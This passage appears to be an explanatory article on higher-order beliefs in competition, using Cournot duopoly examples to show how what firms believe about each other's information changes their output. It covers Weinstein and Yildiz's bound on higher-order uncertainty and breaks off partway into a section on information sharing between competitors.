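# Higher-order beliefs in competition: how what rivals believe about each other's information changes what they do

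## What are higher-order beliefs, and why should a competitor care about them?

In game theory, a higher-order belief is a belief about what somebody else believes. A first-order belief concerns the facts that affect payoffs, such as the strength of demand or a rival's costs. A second-order belief concerns another player's first-order beliefs, a third-order belief concerns another player's second-order beliefs, and so on without end. A player's belief hierarchy is the full list of that player's beliefs at every order.

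Competition gives firms a reason to hold such beliefs. A manufacturer planning next year's output wants to know how much its rivals will make, since their output will push down the price. The rivals' plans depend on what they expect the manufacturer to do, and so on what they know about its costs. They also depend on what the rivals think the manufacturer knows about them. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the game theorist John Harsanyi (1967) blamed this regress of beliefs about beliefs for the slow progress of the theory of games in which players lack information about one another. By his count, a player in a game of n players needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, so a firm in a market of five must form sixteen second-order expectations before it reaches the third order.

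How many orders of belief a competitor can safely ignore depends on the game. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz's *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2002) gives a condition under which beliefs of high order have little effect on what players do. But their *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* (2003) shows that in a wide class of games where more than one action is defensible, a researcher who knows the players' beliefs only up to some finite order cannot tell which of those actions they will take.

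### A market with two firms

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities at the same time and the market sets the price. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output, so if they produce 8 units in total, each unit sells for 4. Firm 2 produces at no cost. Firm 1's unit cost is 0 or 3 with equal chance, and firm 1 learns which before it decides anything.

Call the outputs q₁ and q₂ and firm 1's unit cost c. Firm 1's profit is then

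q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂ − c).

An extra unit earns the going margin but shaves the price of every other unit that firm 1 sells. The two effects cancel at

q₁ = (12 − c − q₂) / 2.

This is firm 1's best response, the action that maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about the facts and the other firm's action. Firm 2, which has no costs, has the best response q₂ = (12 − q₁) / 2. The lecture slides *Nice Games* (Battigalli, 2026) give the same rule for any number of firms: each produces its monopoly output minus half the total output it expects from its rivals.

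Neither firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, so these formulas use the output each firm expects from its rival, which depends on its beliefs. At a best response, the margin a firm expects on each unit equals its own output, so its expected profit is its output squared.

### Private information, and what everybody knows about it

Start with the ordinary textbook case. Firm 1 knows its cost, firm 2 does not, and both firms are fully aware of this.

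Game theorists model such a situation as a Bayesian game. Chance first picks a type for each player, each player learns only its own type, and then all players act simultaneously. A type describes everything a player privately knows and believes. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Static Games with Incomplete Information* define it as a player's private information, which is equivalent here. Firm 1 has two types, low-cost and high-cost. Firm 2 has only one type because it has no private information. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium gives each player a rule that assigns an action to each of its types, such that every type's action is a best response to the other players' rules.

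To find it, suppose firm 2 makes q₂. The low-cost firm 1 answers with (12 − q₂)/2 and the high-cost firm 1 with (9 − q₂)/2, which average out at (10.5 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 cannot tell which of the two it faces, so it best responds to the average:

q₂ = 6 − (10.5 − q₂)/4 = 3.375 + q₂/4.

The solution is q₂ = 4.5, so firm 1 produces 3.75 if its cost is low and 2.25 if its cost is high. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* solves the same duopoly with the firms' roles swapped, and its general formulas give the same numbers. The notes also cover a common mistake, which is to assume that a firm can always respond to its rival's average output. This works here only because profit is linear in the rival's output. Otherwise, the firm has to consider the whole distribution of possible outputs.

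Firm 2 doesn't know whether firm 1's cost is low or high, so it makes 4.5, as if facing an average competitor. It would make 4 if both firms knew that firm 1's cost was low, and 5 if both knew it was high. Firm 2's uncertainty therefore hurts firm 1 when its cost is low, because firm 2 makes more than it otherwise would, and helps firm 1 when its cost is high.

Firm 1 produces 3.75 because it expects firm 2 to produce 4.5, and it expects that because it believes firm 2 gives the two costs even odds. Firm 2 chooses 4.5 only because it believes that firm 1 believes this about it, and firm 1 must be sure of that in turn. The calculation assumes all of these beliefs, and the solution needs every one of them. Course notes from UC San Diego explicitly assume, for a game of this kind, that the uninformed player's beliefs are common knowledge.

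A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. If each student has heard this separately, the fact is mutual knowledge. All of them know it, but each may think she is the only one. When a student says it out loud to the class, it becomes common knowledge. Mutual knowledge to order k lies between the two, with the chain of knowing ending after k steps. In the textbook market, firm 1's cost is private, but firm 2's ignorance of it is common knowledge.

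### Firm 2 finds out

Suppose firm 2 gets hold of firm 1's cost accounts and firm 1 suspects nothing. Firm 1 has no reason to change its plans, so it still makes 3.75 or 2.25. Firm 2 now knows which quantity to expect, so it makes (12 − 3.75)/2 = 4.125 against a low-cost rival and (12 − 2.25)/2 = 4.875 against a high-cost one.

The two firms now disagree about what game they are in, because firm 1 gives zero probability to the well-informed rival it actually faces. In his main theory, Harsanyi assumes away such disagreements by deriving all the players' beliefs from one probability distribution that they all know. He later extended the theory to players whose beliefs cannot be derived from a single distribution. His sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, includes an analysis of how to exploit an opponent's erroneous beliefs, as firm 2 does here.

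Next, suppose that firm 1 discovers the leak and keeps quiet about it. Firm 2 still thinks its secret is safe and goes on making 4.125 or 4.875. Firm 1 anticipates this, so its best response is (12 − 4.125)/2 = 3.9375 when its cost is low and (9 − 4.875)/2 = 2.0625 when its cost is high.

The discovery changes only firm 1's belief about what firm 2 knows, which is a second-order belief. Demand and both firms' costs are the same as before, firm 1 has learned nothing new about the market, and firm 2's knowledge, beliefs and output have not changed. Yet firm 1's output moves by 0.1875 in each case. If its cost is low, firm 1 now expects an informed rival to have cut its output from 4.5 to 4.125, so firm 1 produces more. If its cost is high, it expects the rival to have raised its output, so firm 1 produces less.

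Firm 1's belief changes its output whether or not the belief is true. Suppose firm 2 is as ignorant as in the textbook case, but firm 1 wrongly believes there has been a leak. Firm 1 makes the same 3.9375 at low cost or 2.0625 at high cost, while firm 2 makes 4.5. The error lowers firm 1's average profit by about 0.035. A partial suspicion also changes output. If firm 1 thinks there is an even chance that firm 2 has the accounts, and assumes that an informed firm 2 would be unaware of any suspicion, its output moves exactly half as far from the textbook level, to 3.84375 at low cost.

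Firm 2 could also find out that firm 1 has noticed. It would then make 4.03125 or 4.96875, and firm 1 might discover that as well. Each discovery moves one firm by half as much as the discovery before it. The first move, when firm 2 reads the accounts, is 0.375, and the next two are 0.1875 and 0.09375. The moves halve because a firm's best response changes by half as much as what the firm expects. Weinstein and Yildiz derive a general bound from this kind of damping.

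The process ends where everything is common knowledge, as it would be if firm 1 published its accounts. The two best responses then give q₁ = (12 − 2c)/3 and q₂ = (12 + c)/3. At low cost, each firm produces 4. At high cost, firm 1 produces 2 and firm 2 produces 5.

| Situation | Firm 1's output (low cost; high cost) | Firm 2's output (low cost; high cost) | Firm 1's average profit | Firm 2's average profit |
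|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Firm 2 is ignorant and both know it | 3.75; 2.25 | 4.5; 4.5 | 9.56 | 20.25 |
| (b) Firm 2 has secretly learned the cost | 3.75; 2.25 | 4.125; 4.875 | 9.84 | 20.39 |
| (c) Firm 1 has detected this, unknown to firm 2 | 3.9375; 2.0625 | 4.125; 4.875 | 9.88 | 20.46 |
| (d) Everything is common knowledge | 4; 2 | 4; 5 | 10 | 20.5 |

Publishing firm 1's accounts changes both firms' output, even if firm 2 has already read them in secret and so learns nothing new about firm 1's cost. An old puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same form. Two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Both reach for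 a napkin at the second, because each has worked out that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only a clean face and wiped her own at the first ring. The announcement repeated a fact they both knew, but it gave them knowledge of each other's knowledge, and publication has the same effect in the two-firm market.

### Why both firms gain, and when they would not

Both profit columns rise from top to bottom. The target gains when its rival reads its accounts, and the rival gains when the target finds out. This may be surprising, since one might expect spying to hurt the target and getting caught to hurt the rival.

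Better information on firm 2's side raises both firms' profits by helping each sell more of its output when its margin is wide. The averages stay the same. Across the two possible costs, firm 1 makes 3 units on average and firm 2 makes 4.5 in all four situations, so the average price is always 4.5 as well.

When firm 2 doesn't know firm 1's cost, it sells 4.5 units whether the price turns out to be 3.75 or 5.25. Once it knows the cost, it sells more when firm 1 is weak and the price is high, and less when firm 1 is strong and the price is low. Firm 2 benefits further if firm 1 discovers that firm 2 knows, because firm 1's reaction widens the gap between the two prices. The prices are 4.125 and 4.875 while firm 1 is unaware, and 3.9375 and 5.0625 after it finds out.

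When firm 1's cost is low, an informed firm 2 produces less, which raises firm 1's profit from 14.06 to 15.47. When firm 1's cost is high, firm 2 produces more, which cuts firm 1's profit from 5.06 to 4.22. The gain outweighs the loss because firm 1 sells more units when its cost is low, so a given improvement in the price is worth more. This comparison applies only before firm 1's cost is settled. If firm 1 already knows its cost is high, it would much rather firm 2 stayed uninformed, and full publication would cut its profit to 4.

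In *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, Shapiro (1986) found that sharing cost data raises expected profits for Cournot firms with linear demand and private costs. Shapiro attributes the greater efficiency to lower-cost firms gaining market share and to total output varying less. Both effects appear in the table. Total output varies between 8.25 and 6.75 when firm 2 is ignorant, but only between 8 and 7 when everyone knows everything. Buyers' surplus (the value they get from the good beyond what they pay for it) is half the square of total output here, so they gain more from an unusually large supply than they lose from an unusually small one. Steadier output therefore lowers their average surplus slightly, from 28.41 to 28.25. The firms together gain 0.69, so total welfare still rises, as Shapiro found.

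None of these results holds for every kind of information. Consider an example in which the secret is the state of demand rather than firm 1's cost. Both firms produce at no cost, and the price is equally likely to be 15 minus total output or 9 minus total output. Which firms know the state of demand is common knowledge. If only firm 1 knows, it produces 5.5 when demand is high and 2.5 when it is low, while firm 2 always produces 4. Firm 1's average profit is 18.25 and firm 2's is 16. If both firms know, each produces 5 or 3 and earns an average of 17, so firm 2 gains 1 and firm 1 loses 1.25.

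The difference depends on whether good news for one firm is also good news for the other. A low cost at firm 1 is bad news for firm 2, so if firm 2 knows about it, firm 2 produces less just when firm 1 most wants to sell. Strong demand is good news for both, so if firm 2 knows about it, both firms produce more at the same time, and firm 1 gains less from the strong demand. Basar and Ho (1974) found this pattern in an early duopoly model, where better information for one firm raised its own average profit and lowered the other's. Sakai traces the study of information exchange between duopolists who face a common demand risk back to that paper. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, call the industry-wide version of this result the traditional conclusion. It holds that Cournot firms facing demand shocks share no information if the only agreements available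 are industry-wide.

So a firm that asks whether it should worry about a rival's knowledge has to ask first what the knowledge is about.

### Where models stop

The textbook version of the market needed only two possible costs and one probability, because the rest followed from common knowledge. Economists usually build models this way, and Weinstein and Yildiz question the habit. They observe that most economic theories treat a player's type as just a belief about some underlying fact, such as a firm's marginal cost or the value of an object to a buyer. Modellers rarely add beliefs about the other players' beliefs. Those who leave them out assume that, once the first-order beliefs are specified, all the higher-order ones are common knowledge. In a later paper, *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz make the broader claim that virtually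 all economic models include some common-knowledge assumption.

The assumption is easy to miss because it is usually implicit in a probability distribution. In one of Weinstein and Yildiz's examples, the unknown fact is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each player sees that number plus some noise. A single parameter v, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the signals are. A player who sees the signal x expects the number to be vx and expects the other player's expectation to be v²x. At the k-th order, the expectation is vᵏx. With v at 0.8 and a signal of 1, the expectations are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. By choosing one parameter, the modeller specified an infinite hierarchy of beliefs without having to consider whether any real player's third-order expectation is 0.512.

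Current work on oligopoly is similar. In the Cournot model of *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026), suppliers do not know the state of demand, and each sees a private signal with normally distributed noise of a stated variance. The signals might represent advance orders or regional sales leads. This set-up is standard in the literature on information sharing because it makes the equilibrium calculable. A reader who treats the stated distributions as common knowledge can derive what every supplier believes about every other supplier's beliefs, at all orders.

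Harsanyi, whose framework made these models possible, is not to blame for the habit. In his own example, two firms are in a price war, and neither knows exactly how much the other knows about its costs. Of the four chance events in his model, two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. A firm's type therefore combines its costs, resources and information, so the model can include a firm that is unsure whether its accounts have leaked. Even so, both firms know the joint distribution of the four events, so the model still assumes common knowledge, but at a higher level of beliefs. To remove that assumption, theorists use the universal type space, in which the types are all the coherent belief hierarchies a player could have.

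Some modellers do write the hierarchy out by hand. *Data as Commodity* (2025) concerns players who bet on a coin and trade information about it, and an appendix lists who believes what about whom. One uninformed player gives the coin even odds and supposes that the best-informed player does too, because he cannot conceive of anyone who knows more than he does. The seller of the data knows that her buyer's probability is 0.65 and that the buyer thinks hers is the same. The uninformed player and the buyer are both mistaken about what someone else believes, as firm 1 is while firm 2 secretly reads its accounts. Even here, the model's assumptions about who can suspect what reduce the infinite list to a few numbers.

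Modellers have to simplify players' beliefs in some such way, but nobody can check the part they fill in. Weinstein and Yildiz doubt that anyone could ever know a player's high-order beliefs with any precision. If those beliefs have a large effect, the prediction depends heavily on an arbitrary choice by the modeller. They imagine a researcher who can observe only the first k orders of belief, a limit they consider all the more plausible because the players themselves will have put only part of their beliefs into words. Yildiz, writing alone, describes real players as having vague beliefs about payoffs and vaguer ones about each other's beliefs. The types in a model are the modeller's device for representing these beliefs.

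If that researcher studies the two-firm market when firm 1's cost is low, she might first establish that firm 2 knows the cost. This rules out only one of the four situations, the one in which firm 2 is ignorant, and firm 1's output could still be 3.75, 3.9375 or 4. If she then establishes that firm 1 knows that firm 2 knows, that leaves 3.9375 or 4. These differ by less than two per cent, so she might reasonably stop there. The difference is small because each firm adjusts its output by only half of any change in the output it expects from its rival. Weinstein and Yildiz compare their Cournot example with a game in which a player's best response can move by more than the rival's action does. In that game, each further order of belief can affect behaviour more than the one below it, and a modeller who makes wrong assumptions about the high orders can end up with a very different prediction.

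## How many layers of belief matter when two firms compete?

When firm 2 read firm 1's accounts, each further discovery about who knew what moved output by half as much as the one before. That market had a single secret, and the firms could be wrong only about who had learned it, whereas real firms can disagree about almost anything, including each other's opinions. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the halving was not an accident of the example. They begin with a market in which demand is uncertain and the firms may hold any beliefs about it and about each other, then extend the argument to a large class of games. The final version of their paper, *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2007.

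### Output as a sum of beliefs

Two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of θ minus their total output. Neither firm knows θ, the strength of demand, but everything else about the market is common knowledge. Write E₁[θ] for firm 1's expectation of θ. As before, firm 1's best response is its monopoly output minus half the output it expects from its rival:

q₁ = ½E₁[θ] − ½E₁[q₂].

Firm 2 follows the same rule with the labels swapped, and firm 1 knows this. So firm 1 can replace q₂ with firm 2's rule, which gives

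q₁ = ½E₁[θ] − ¼E₁E₂[θ] + ¼E₁E₂[q₁].

Here E₁E₂[θ] is firm 1's second-order expectation, the level of demand that it expects firm 2 to expect. The last term contains the output that firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect from firm 1. Firm 1's own rule can go in there, then firm 2's again, and so on:

q₁ = ½E₁[θ] − ¼E₁E₂[θ] + ⅛E₁E₂E₁[θ] − ¹⁄₁₆E₁E₂E₁E₂[θ] + …

Once the sum contains k expectations of θ, the leftover term is an expected output divided by 2ᵏ. If outputs always lie between 0 and 1, anyone who knows the first k expectations knows firm 1's output to within 1/2ᵏ.

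The signs alternate because the firms are rivals. A firm that expects strong demand produces more. If it thinks its rival also expects strong demand, it cuts its output somewhat, because it expects the rival to produce more. If it also thinks the rival believes that it expects strong demand, it expects the rival to produce less, so it restores part of the cut.

Suppose it is common knowledge that both firms expect demand of 12, so each makes 4. Firm 1 then commissions a market study that raises its own expectation to 13. If firm 2 does not suspect that the study exists, it still makes 4 and firm 1 makes (13 − 4)/2 = 4.5. If both firms read the study together, expectations at every order rise to 13 and each firm makes 13/3, or about 4.33. Firm 1 expects demand of 13 in both cases, but its beliefs at every order from the second upward differ, and together these differences change its output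 by a sixth of a unit.

### Two firms with noisy signals

The usual textbook model falls between these two cases. Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 12 and variance 1, and each firm observes it with independent noise. The signal reliability v is 0.5, so the noise has the same variance as demand. As in the earlier example with normal signals, a firm whose signal is x above the mean has a kth-order expectation vᵏx above the mean.

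If x is the distance of a firm's signal from the mean, the terms of the series are 0.25x, −0.0625x, 0.0156x and −0.0039x, each a quarter the size of the one before. The series sums to 0.2x. A firm that sees a signal of 14 expects demand of 13 and makes 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. This is between the 4.5 it makes when the study is secret and the 4.33 it makes when the study is shared.

In general the sum is v/(2 + v). Since the firm's expectation of demand has moved by vx, it turns a fraction 1/(2 + v) of any revision into extra output. That fraction falls from a half towards a third as signals become more reliable, because a firm with a reliable signal has better reason to think that its rival has received the same good news.

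The running totals are 0.25, 0.1875, 0.2031 and 0.1992, so a modeller who stopped at the third order would overstate the firm's reaction by less than two per cent. The totals converge this quickly partly because of the signals. With v at 0.5, each order of expectation is half as far from the mean as the one below it, because both firms know how much noise there is and allow for it. If the firms' beliefs didn't follow this pattern, the only damping would come from the best response, which halves the weight on each successive order. Weinstein and Yildiz rely only on this second kind of damping.

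### Global stability and the bound

Outside the linear case, a firm's best response can depend on the whole probability distribution of its rival's output and on how that output varies with demand. To compare a change in the rival's action with the resulting change in the firm's response, we then need a measure of distance between forecasts, which are joint distributions of demand and rival output.

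To measure the distance between the two forecasts, Weinstein and Yildiz pair the rival outputs in one with those in the other, separately at each demand level, and take the smallest average gap that any pairing gives. For example, a firm might think weak and strong demand are equally likely. In one forecast its rival makes 3 units when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong, and in the other it makes 5 and 3. The forecasts have the same average output but are 2 apart, because the rival's output differs by 2 at each demand level. The linear Cournot firm responds only to the average, so it would not react to the switch. A firm that suffered more from extra competition when demand is weak would react. A change in higher-order beliefs can produce this kind of switch by altering what the firm thinks its rival knows.

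Global stability under uncertainty means that when two forecasts share the same beliefs about demand, the best responses to them differ by at most b times the distance between the forecasts, where b is a fixed number below 1. In the linear duopoly, b is ½.

The theorem concerns two types of the same player who share all their beliefs up to order k and may differ in any way above it. Under global stability, their equilibrium actions differ by at most

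bᵏ × D,

where D is the largest gap between any two equilibrium actions of a player across all possible types. D has to be finite, so actions must lie in a bounded range.

The proof is by induction. At k = 0 the bound is D, which holds by definition. Suppose the bound holds for types who agree up to order k − 1, and consider two types of firm 1 who agree up to order k. They have the same beliefs about demand and about firm 2's beliefs up to order k − 1. Each type of firm 2 that the first considers possible can therefore be paired with one that the second considers possible, with the same level of demand and the same beliefs up to order k − 1. By assumption, the outputs in each pair differ by at most bᵏ⁻¹D, so the two types' forecasts of firm 2's output differ by no more than that. Under global stability, their own outputs differ by at most b times the difference in their forecasts, and so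 by at most bᵏD.

For example, suppose it is common knowledge that demand lies between 11 and 13. Equilibrium output can then be anywhere from 3 to 5. Firm 1 produces 5 if it is sure that demand is 13, sure that firm 2 is sure it is 11, sure that firm 2 is sure that firm 1 is sure it is 13, and so on, with the two values alternating at each higher order. If a researcher interviews firm 1's managers and finds an expectation of 12 at every order she asks about, she can narrow the range as follows.

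| Orders of expectation established | Firm 1's possible output | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.75 to 4.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.875 to 4.125 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3.992 to 4.008 | 0.016 |

Each width is exactly bᵏD, so the theorem's bound cannot be improved for this market without ruling out some beliefs.

Global stability also means that, if every belief has a single best response, each type has only one rationalizable action, so the game has only one equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not a best response to anything that remains. In the example, no firm produces more than 6.5, its monopoly output when demand is 13. A firm that knows this about its rival never produces less than (11 − 6.5)/2 = 2.25. This lowers the maximum output to 5.375, which in turn raises the minimum to 2.8125.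 Repeating these steps brings the maximum toward 5 and the minimum toward 3. For a firm with one particular hierarchy of beliefs, the same procedure converges to a single output.

The proviso about single best responses matters in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can never do better than to bid her own valuation, but other bids often do just as well, so the auction has several equilibria. The bound on higher-order beliefs covers only the equilibria in which players choose among their best responses in a stable way, as they do when everyone bids her valuation.

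### How many orders are enough?

To find how many orders of belief are needed, a researcher can set bᵏ equal to the tolerable error, as a share of D, and solve for k. When b is ½, an error of 1 per cent gives k = log 100 / log 2 = 6.6, which rounds up to seven orders. Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent takes only three more, because the bound shrinks exponentially as k rises.

The one-per-cent standard requires more orders as b rises, with 44 needed at b = 0.9 and 459 at b = 0.99. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that the calculation is only a theoretical exercise and that the required order may be too high to be useful in practice. It is hard to imagine a manager who could state even a seventh-order expectation, which for firm 1 is what it expects firm 2 to expect firm 1 to expect firm 2 to expect firm 1 to expect firm 2 to expect firm 1 to expect about demand.

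The caution is fair, but the bound describes the worst case. The extremes in the table require each firm to be certain that the other is certain of the opposite conclusion about the market. Many predictions also tolerate a wide margin of error. If a theory predicts only that firm 1 will make more than 3.7 units, two orders of belief are enough to confirm it. Weinstein and Yildiz recommend finding out how much error a prediction can tolerate, then verifying only as many orders of belief as that margin requires. They present the theorem as a contribution to the economist Robert Wilson's 1987 programme of making game theory useful for practical problems by assuming less and less common knowledge.

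### A test with second derivatives

When each action is a single number, Weinstein and Yildiz offer a way to check global stability using only the payoff function. This avoids having to compare every possible pair of forecasts, which would be impossible.

At a best response, one more unit of output adds nothing to profit. If the rival then expands by a unit, firm 1's marginal profit changes by the cross derivative ∂²u₁/∂q₁∂q₂, where u₁ is its profit. To bring marginal profit back to zero, firm 1 has to adjust its own output, and each unit of adjustment changes marginal profit by ∂²u₁/∂q₁². The slope of the best response is therefore the ratio of the two, apart from its sign. The test for a duopoly is

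b₁ = max |∂²u₁/∂q₁∂q₂| / min |∂²u₁/∂q₁²| < 1,

and the same for firm 2. The maximum and the minimum range over all actions and all states of demand. They may come from different states, which makes the test stricter than a check on the slope at each point. An uncertain firm needs the stricter version because its marginal profit is an average over many states. If the second derivatives vary little, the two conditions nearly coincide. Payoffs must also be strictly concave in the player's own action, with a second derivative that stays clear of zero, and the actions must form an interval or the best responses must stay away from the edges.

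In the linear duopoly the cross derivative is −1 and the own derivative is −2, so b is again ½. If each extra unit raises a firm's marginal cost by 1, however, the own derivative becomes −3, b falls to ⅓, and five orders of belief are enough to meet the one-per-cent standard. If each extra unit instead lowers marginal cost by ½, as it might in an industry with economies of scale, b rises to ⅔ and meeting the standard takes twelve orders. If marginal cost falls as fast as the price does, b reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. Economies of scale make a firm react more strongly to its rival because cutting output raises its marginal cost, which makes it want to cut further.

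One firm may respond more than one-for-one to its rival if the other responds weakly enough. A two-player game passes the test if the product of the two players' largest slopes is below 1, so slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 pass. With more players, the test adds up the effects of all rivals, which makes it harder to pass. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz work out how far beliefs can move equilibrium in a class of games, including many that fail the test.

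### When each order matters more than the last

Weinstein and Yildiz's second example has the same structure as the duopoly but allows a steeper response. Each of two players wants to match the state θ plus b times the other player's action, so player 1's best response is

a₁ = E₁[θ] + b × E₁[a₂].

Repeated substitution gives

a₁ = E₁[θ] + bE₁E₂[θ] + b²E₁E₂E₁[θ] + …,

with a weight of bᵏ⁻¹ on the expectation at order k. If b is below 1 the weights shrink, as they do in the Cournot market. If b is 1.5 they grow by half at every order.

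Suppose player 1's tenth-order expectation rises by 0.01 and the others stay the same. The chain of beliefs ends with an imagined player 2 who expects the state to be 0.01 higher and so chooses an action 0.01 higher. The imagined player 1 who anticipates this moves by 0.015, the imagined player 2 who anticipates that moves by 0.0225, and after nine such steps the real player 1 moves by about 0.38. In the Cournot market, the same change would move output by about 0.00001.

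The standard model hides this. Suppose that θ has a mean of 0 and that the players see the same kind of signals as the two firms did. Provided bv is not exactly 1, the game has an equilibrium in which a player with signal x chooses

vx / (1 − bv).

With b at 1.5 and v at 0.5, this is 2x, which looks harmless. The terms that add up to it shrink by a quarter at each order because the expectations fall faster than the weights rise. The figures for a signal of 1 are as follows.

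| Order | Expectation in the model | Weight at b = 1.5 | Contribution to the action | Effect of a 0.01 error in the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 5.06 | 0.158 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 38.4 | 0.038 | 0.384 |

The tenth-order contribution is small only because the assumed distribution of signals puts the tenth-order expectation at about 0.001. If that expectation is really 0.011, the action is 2.38 instead of 2, so a modeller who looked only at the contributions would wrongly conclude that the tenth order hardly matters. Weinstein and Yildiz make this point in a footnote, where they call the formula "seemingly intuitive". It is perhaps the most useful warning in the paper, because a convergent formula would reassure an economist that the model is sound.

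Larger changes in higher-order beliefs can reverse the prediction. A player with a signal of 1 expects the state to be 0.5 and chooses 2. If it were common knowledge that the state is 0.5, the player's first-order expectation would be the same, but the only action that is a best response to itself would be −1, because −1 = 0.5 + 1.5 × (−1). In the Cournot market, the comparable change from private signals to common knowledge moved output only from 4.4 to 4.33.

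Once bv exceeds 1, the formula can have a player choose a lower action after receiving good news. With v at 0.8, it gives −4x, even though every term in the series is positive and larger than the one before. The series no longer converges, so it cannot explain the equilibrium that the formula describes.

Rationalizability also stops narrowing the prediction. Suppose everyone knows that the state is 0 and that actions must lie between −10 and 10. If b is 1.5, any action a in that range is a best response to a/1.5, which is also in the range, so the procedure that left a single output in the Cournot market eliminates nothing here. Weinstein and Yildiz base their companion result on this multiplicity of rationalizable actions.

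### Earlier work and an objection from Morris

Economists had already found this regress in models of firms that learn from one another. Townsend (1983), in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*, modelled firms in separate markets that invest without knowing how much of a rise in demand is permanent and common to all the markets. If firms in two markets can see each other's prices, they try to learn about demand from them. But each market's price depends on past investment there, and so on the beliefs of its firms, which depend in turn on beliefs in the other market, in what Townsend called an infinite regress. Firms in one market do not compete with those in the other, so they need beliefs about beliefs only to interpret prices. In the Cournot duopoly, a firm cares about its rival's beliefs because they affect the rival's output, which lowers the price.

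Townsend cut the regress short by assuming that everyone learns all the shocks after a fixed number of periods. He could then guess how average forecasts behave, work out each market's best forecast given that guess, average the results and start again. The procedure converged to eight decimal places within ten rounds, but he had not proved that it must, because he had not shown that each round brings any two guesses closer together. Chahrour and Jurado (2024), in *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, confirmed his conjecture that without the simplifying assumption no finite list of variables can describe the equilibrium exactly, though a finite list might still come very close. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem gives only an approximate result, and it covers players who act once, so it does not show how fast the regress fades in Townsend's economy.

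The missing property is called contraction, and it is central to Nyarko's (1997) *Convergence in Economic Models with Bayesian Hierarchies of Beliefs*. His players start out not knowing the fundamentals of the game and hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. Their actions converge to the Nash equilibrium of the true game if the best responses are a contraction and the players' beliefs agree on which events are possible. If their beliefs don't agree on this, actions may cycle forever. If the best responses are not a contraction, any random sequence of actions is consistent with players who maximise their payoffs and update their beliefs correctly.

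When best responses are unique, global stability implies Nyarko's contraction property. Nyarko's results implied that the effect of higher-order beliefs must eventually die out, and Weinstein and Yildiz added the rate. The rate is the more useful result for researchers, because without it the effect could last for seven orders of belief or seven hundred. Linear best responses remain a convenient setting for this work. Golub and Morris (2020) study games in which many players each want to match an outside variable and one another, and characterise how play depends on private information, differences in prior beliefs and the network of who wants to coordinate with whom.

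An earlier manuscript, Stephen Morris's *Typical Types* (2002), seems to contradict the theorem. It considers a class of games that all satisfy global stability and finds that agreement on the first k orders of belief does not guarantee similar behaviour. Equilibrium is uniformly continuous only under a much stricter definition of closeness, which requires beliefs to be similar at all orders at once. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that Morris considers worst cases because he requires uniformity, while they study one fixed game.

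Both can be right. For any given b below 1, some finite number of orders is enough, such as the 7, 44 or 459 above, but that number grows without limit as b approaches 1, so no single cut-off works for every stable game. The reply is useful to an economist who is studying a particular market and can estimate how strongly its firms react to each other, but less useful to someone who wants to write down a simplified set of beliefs before choosing a game to use it in.

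Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) took up that second problem in *Topologies on types*. They count two types as close only if the same actions are nearly rationalizable for both in every game. They use a version of Rubinstein's email game to show that agreement at more and more orders does not make types close in this sense, because a doubt at a very high order changes what players will do. They also prove that finite types, meaning types from models with finitely many types, can approximate any type, however complicated its hierarchy. They note that this approximation works game by game, and that the same finite type cannot approximate an infinite one in all games at once.

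## Should competitors share what they know?

In the market with noisy signals, each firm had to guess its rival's estimate of demand from its own. The firms could instead tell each other their estimates. Trade associations often do this for their members, and *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby, 1988) gives the semiconductor industry as an example. Since the early 1980s, economists have asked whether competing firms gain from such exchanges when they do not collude.

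The standard model has two stages. Before receiving its signal, each firm commits either to share it or to keep it private. The signals then arrive, an agency passes on what the firms promised to share, and the firms choose their outputs or prices. In *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing* (Li 1985), a firm may also commit to sharing part of its data. Every firm sees how much the others have shared, and none can misreport its signal.

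### Pooling signals in the two-firm market

In the earlier market, demand has a mean of 12 and a variance of 1. Each firm's signal adds independent noise with variance 1, so v is 0.5. Suppose firm 1 sees a signal of 14 and firm 2 sees 13. Firm 1 expects demand of 13 from its own signal alone. The best estimate from both signals is 12 plus a third of their combined distance from the mean, which is also 13. Firm 1's first-order belief is therefore the same whether or not the firms pool their signals, and only its higher-order beliefs differ.

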